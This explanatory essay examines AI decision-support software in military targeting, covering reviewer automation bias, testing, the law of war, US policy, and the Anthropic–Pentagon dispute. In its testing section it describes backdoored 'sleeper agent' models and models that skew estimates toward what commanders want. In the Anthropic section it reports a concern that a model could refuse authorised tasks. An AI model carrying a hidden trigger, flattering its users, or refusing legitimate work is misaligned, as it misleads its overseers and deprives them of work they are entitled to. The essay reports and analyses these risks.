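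Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software does something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Practice on rare items might help because people miss them more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

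A headquarters could test its reviewers by planting errors in the target list, such as an old position or a school labelled as a barracks. The results would also help estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70 percent, and found 70 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 100 real errors, of which about 30 got through. The margin of error on the catch rate is about ±13 percentage points, and the estimate of missed errors will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The software must withdraw every planted target before the list reaches anyone who can order a strike, so it would be safer to begin with exercises.

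### Scope, data, training and testing

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders on scope, data and human-machine interaction. It says commanders should set a system's scope by deciding when, where and for what purpose a unit may use it. For example, a tool tested on supply routes in a desert shouldn't plan a landing on a defended coast without new tests. CSET also asks whether the training data support the system's conclusions. Combat data are scarce, so traditional intelligence methods may sometimes be more valuable.

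CSET also recommends regular certification of units and formal qualifications for operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Each unit would have a "responsible AI officer" to report mistakes and near-failures, much as armed forces already report accidents. These are sensible extensions of military safety practice, but CSET supports them with analysis rather than trials.

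There is some evidence that training helps. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, instruction about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible reason is that it is easier to learn to doubt a label on the screen than to look for something the screen doesn't show. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though that comparison couldn't isolate the effect of training.

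Testing a system in the conditions of use takes more work than a single demonstration. If it makes no mistakes on 300 independent items, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent (roughly 3/300). At 5,000 recommendations a day, an error rate just under 1 percent would mean up to 50 mistakes daily. The result applies only to conditions similar to those tested, so testers need new samples when snow falls or the enemy changes its camouflage.

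Such a test could miss some faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models that an adversary has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. They also warn that a model may skew its answers toward what officers want, for instance by underestimating civilian harm. Testers can look for the second fault by requesting the same estimate with and without a hint about what the commander wants. Hidden triggers are much harder to find because testers don't know which inputs to try.

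### Limits on approvals

All these checks compete for the same people. The table shows how the work adds up for 1,000 recommendations, using invented but plausible times.

| Safeguard | Time added | Running total, in reviewer-minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One ten-minute check of every item | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewer's own judgement first, two minutes each | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Independent second review of the riskiest 100 items, 12 minutes each | 1,200 | 13,200 |
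| Twenty planted errors, 12 minutes each | 240 | 13,440 |

The 20 reviewers in the earlier example have 14,400 minutes a day between them, so with all of these safeguards they could handle about 1,070 recommendations a day, or 53 each. Handling 5,000 a day would take 94 reviewers.

If each person could approve only a limited number of recommendations, a commander would have to add staff or strike fewer targets. The limit would need an exception for emergencies such as incoming missiles, and that exception could easily become routine. A minimum review time per recommendation would be even easier to evade, because a reviewer could leave the window open and do something else. None of the public rules discussed below sets such a limit, and the experiments above didn't test one.

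### Duties under the law of war

The law of war puts duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out these duties in the most detail. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but its central rules on attacks are widely accepted as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

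| Duty | What it requires | What software could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Evidence about who uses a building |
| Verification | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | A search for newer images or conflicting records |
| Precautions | Choose methods and timing that minimise civilian harm, and cancel if the target proves not to be military | A comparison of weapons and times of day |
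| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | An estimate of deaths and damage |

A machine's score can't settle these legal questions. If there is doubt about whether a school or another normally civilian building serves a military purpose, the Protocol presumes that it doesn't, but sets no percentage of certainty that would remove the doubt. Similarly, an optimiser can subtract expected civilian deaths from a plan's score only if somebody decides how much each death counts. The law sets no numerical weight for civilian lives against military advantage, so choosing one is part of the commander's judgement.

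### What is feasible when haste is a choice?

Protocols to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A ten-minute check may not be feasible if a launcher is about to fire on a town, but that is much harder to argue if the target is a building that has been on a target list for years.

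The duty to verify targets is difficult to apply when the attacker chose the deadline. Delay can lose surprise or let the enemy disperse, and these are genuine military considerations. But if any deadline excused an attacker from verifying a target, the attacker could avoid the duty by setting a short one. It seems more reasonable to require a reason for haste that applies to the particular target. Surprise may justify striking an air defence radar in the first hour of a war, but it is a weak reason for striking an unverified building that will still be there next week.

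Faster software can also make more precautions feasible. If a program can compare old and new images in a minute, an army that owns it has less excuse for skipping the comparison.

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, the legal scholars who warned of action bias, are more worried about how the software affects the people doing the checking. Kahn and colleagues cite their 2025 work among warnings that badly integrated systems can turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of software output. On this view, the software can put compliance with the law at risk even if a person approves every strike. If an officer approves a target because the software listed it, and the software listed it because of an old label, nobody has verified the target. Kahn and colleagues blame people and procedures rather than the software.

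The opposing view is that faster, better-informed staffs can comply more fully because they have more time for legal questions, as Kahn hopes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who are otherwise critical, give an example of how this might work. A target is about to move, and the only weapon nearby has a larger blast radius than the one planned. The system flags this and updates its estimate of civilian harm so that the commander and a military lawyer can weigh the new risk. A staff working by hand might not have time to recalculate it.

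An army could test which effect is stronger by comparing how long analysts and lawyers spend on each target, and how many errors they catch, before and after it adopts the software.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, says people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when these weapons use force.

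Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this leaves a gap, because the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks options. A missile test measures whether the missile goes where its operator sends it. At Minab, the missiles apparently did, and the problem was the information that led people to send them there.

Despite the gap, the legal duties that govern attacks still apply to the use of these systems. Kahn also reads the American standard of appropriate human judgement as covering the full range of military AI, but that standard is too broad to create specific requirements for testing and review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a legal review of each decision support system, readable logs, a named person accountable for each engagement, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting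 cycle. The target reviews could take more time than reviewers have. Reviewing 1,000 targets three times, at ten minutes per review, would take 30,000 minutes, about twice what the 20 reviewers have.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the White House announced the memorandum in early June, so the deadline fell in early September. No updated version appears to be public, and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 text on 16 September. The memorandum doesn't explicitly tell the Pentagon to include decision support, so an update could leave the gap in place. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s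 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text envisions AI starting actions while humans monitor them, whereas in current systems a human starts the action. If humans only monitor, an action could go ahead because nobody objected in time. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike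 targets autonomously.

### Congress and the September hearing

A draft of the annual defence bill would go further than the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets, and to let people intervene or take manual control. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy that adapts, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The bill's effect on software that only advises would depend on how the final law defines the systems it covers.

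The bill has moved slowly. The House narrowly passed its version in July, and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version the same month in protest over the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong AI rules. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a final text.

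The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, heard the main criticisms of human approval at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

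Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, proposed judging a system's risk by whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions, as well as by its autonomy. These questions apply to a target list as much as to a drone. Oliverio reports Chapa's warning that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output. Testers could check for this by moving a vehicle slightly in an image or rewording a report and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The testimony was expert opinion and included no new measurements of how often reviewers fail.

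### International rules

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers more than weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It says states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This wording is broad enough to include an officer reviewing a target list. But the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't set a minimum standard for the training.

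The main UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, but the group works by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. Its mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software whose recommendations need a person's approval. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on military AI more broadly.

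Allies also describe the human role differently. The Cove, a website for Australian Army professionals, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under any of these, a commander could interpret "appropriate" as permitting or forbidding a three-minute review. Allied staffs working from the same target list would need a more specific rule, such as a limit on how old the evidence can be.

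### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to limit how armed forces use its model. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract for Claude to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, it argued that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said private suppliers shouldn't dictate military operations.

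Negotiations broke down in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says this label was historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic's Claude was so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it in the Iran campaign, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

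The two resulting lawsuits have had different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found no evidence of a backdoor into deployed models, and accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

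On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The judges didn't question the company's good intentions, but held that its motives weren't the issue. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) also describes it as weighing its options.

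The June presidential memorandum also supports the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to ensure that companies cannot disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with temporary exceptions.

Both sides have a point about reliability, since people could die if a model refuses a legitimate request during a battle or makes lethal decisions badly. But neither of Anthropic's two limits would stop a system from recommending targets for a person to approve, so even if the company won completely, it would do little about the problems at Minab. Contract limits also depend on which supplier the military chooses, and the public can't vote a supplier out.

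### Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

Software might recommend a strike on a warehouse that became a clinic last year, and patients might die after an officer approves it. The state would be the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because it answers for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime. Getting it to admit fault or pay compensation may still be difficult. The June memorandum would not help the victims' families in court, since it states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

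The 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how individual responsibility can disappear. Planners misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy's old address. The United States paid compensation, but a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign for the war crimes prosecutor found that the aircrew weren't responsible for being given the wrong target. The committee also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials at another agency had given them wrong information. The error happened without AI, but software that combines dozens of databases lets more people plausibly claim that someone else supplied the mistake. The Centre for Military Studies also warns that large amounts of data can make it harder to assign responsibility.

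A commander's responsibility depends largely on what they knew and controlled. A commander who approves a strike on convincing but false evidence may have done nothing wrong, but one who ignores warnings about old records, or sets a pace that leaves no time to check them, can be held responsible for that decision. Staff can also be at fault, for example if an analyst sees that a warehouse has become a clinic and tells nobody, but there is little reason to blame a reviewer who had three minutes and no access to newer images.

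The developer's liability depends on the contract and on what it told the buyer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence against some lawsuits. The defence applies if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about. If a court applied similar reasoning to the clinic case, it would matter whether the developer had told the military that its software didn't check the age of a record.

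In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Kahn expects accountability to work much as it does when a ship runs aground, with armed forces writing rules that assign responsibility to commanders and operators. The comparison is fair if AI systems keep an equivalent of the ship's log. Investigators would need to know what the screen showed, how old the evidence was, which software version produced the recommendation, and how long the reviewer spent on it.

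Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable person for each engagement, which would make it harder to shift blame. But if that person is whoever clicks "approve", the rule could protect the people who made a proper check impossible. It would be fairer to name the officer who sets how many targets the staff must clear each day, and to give that officer the authority to lower the number.
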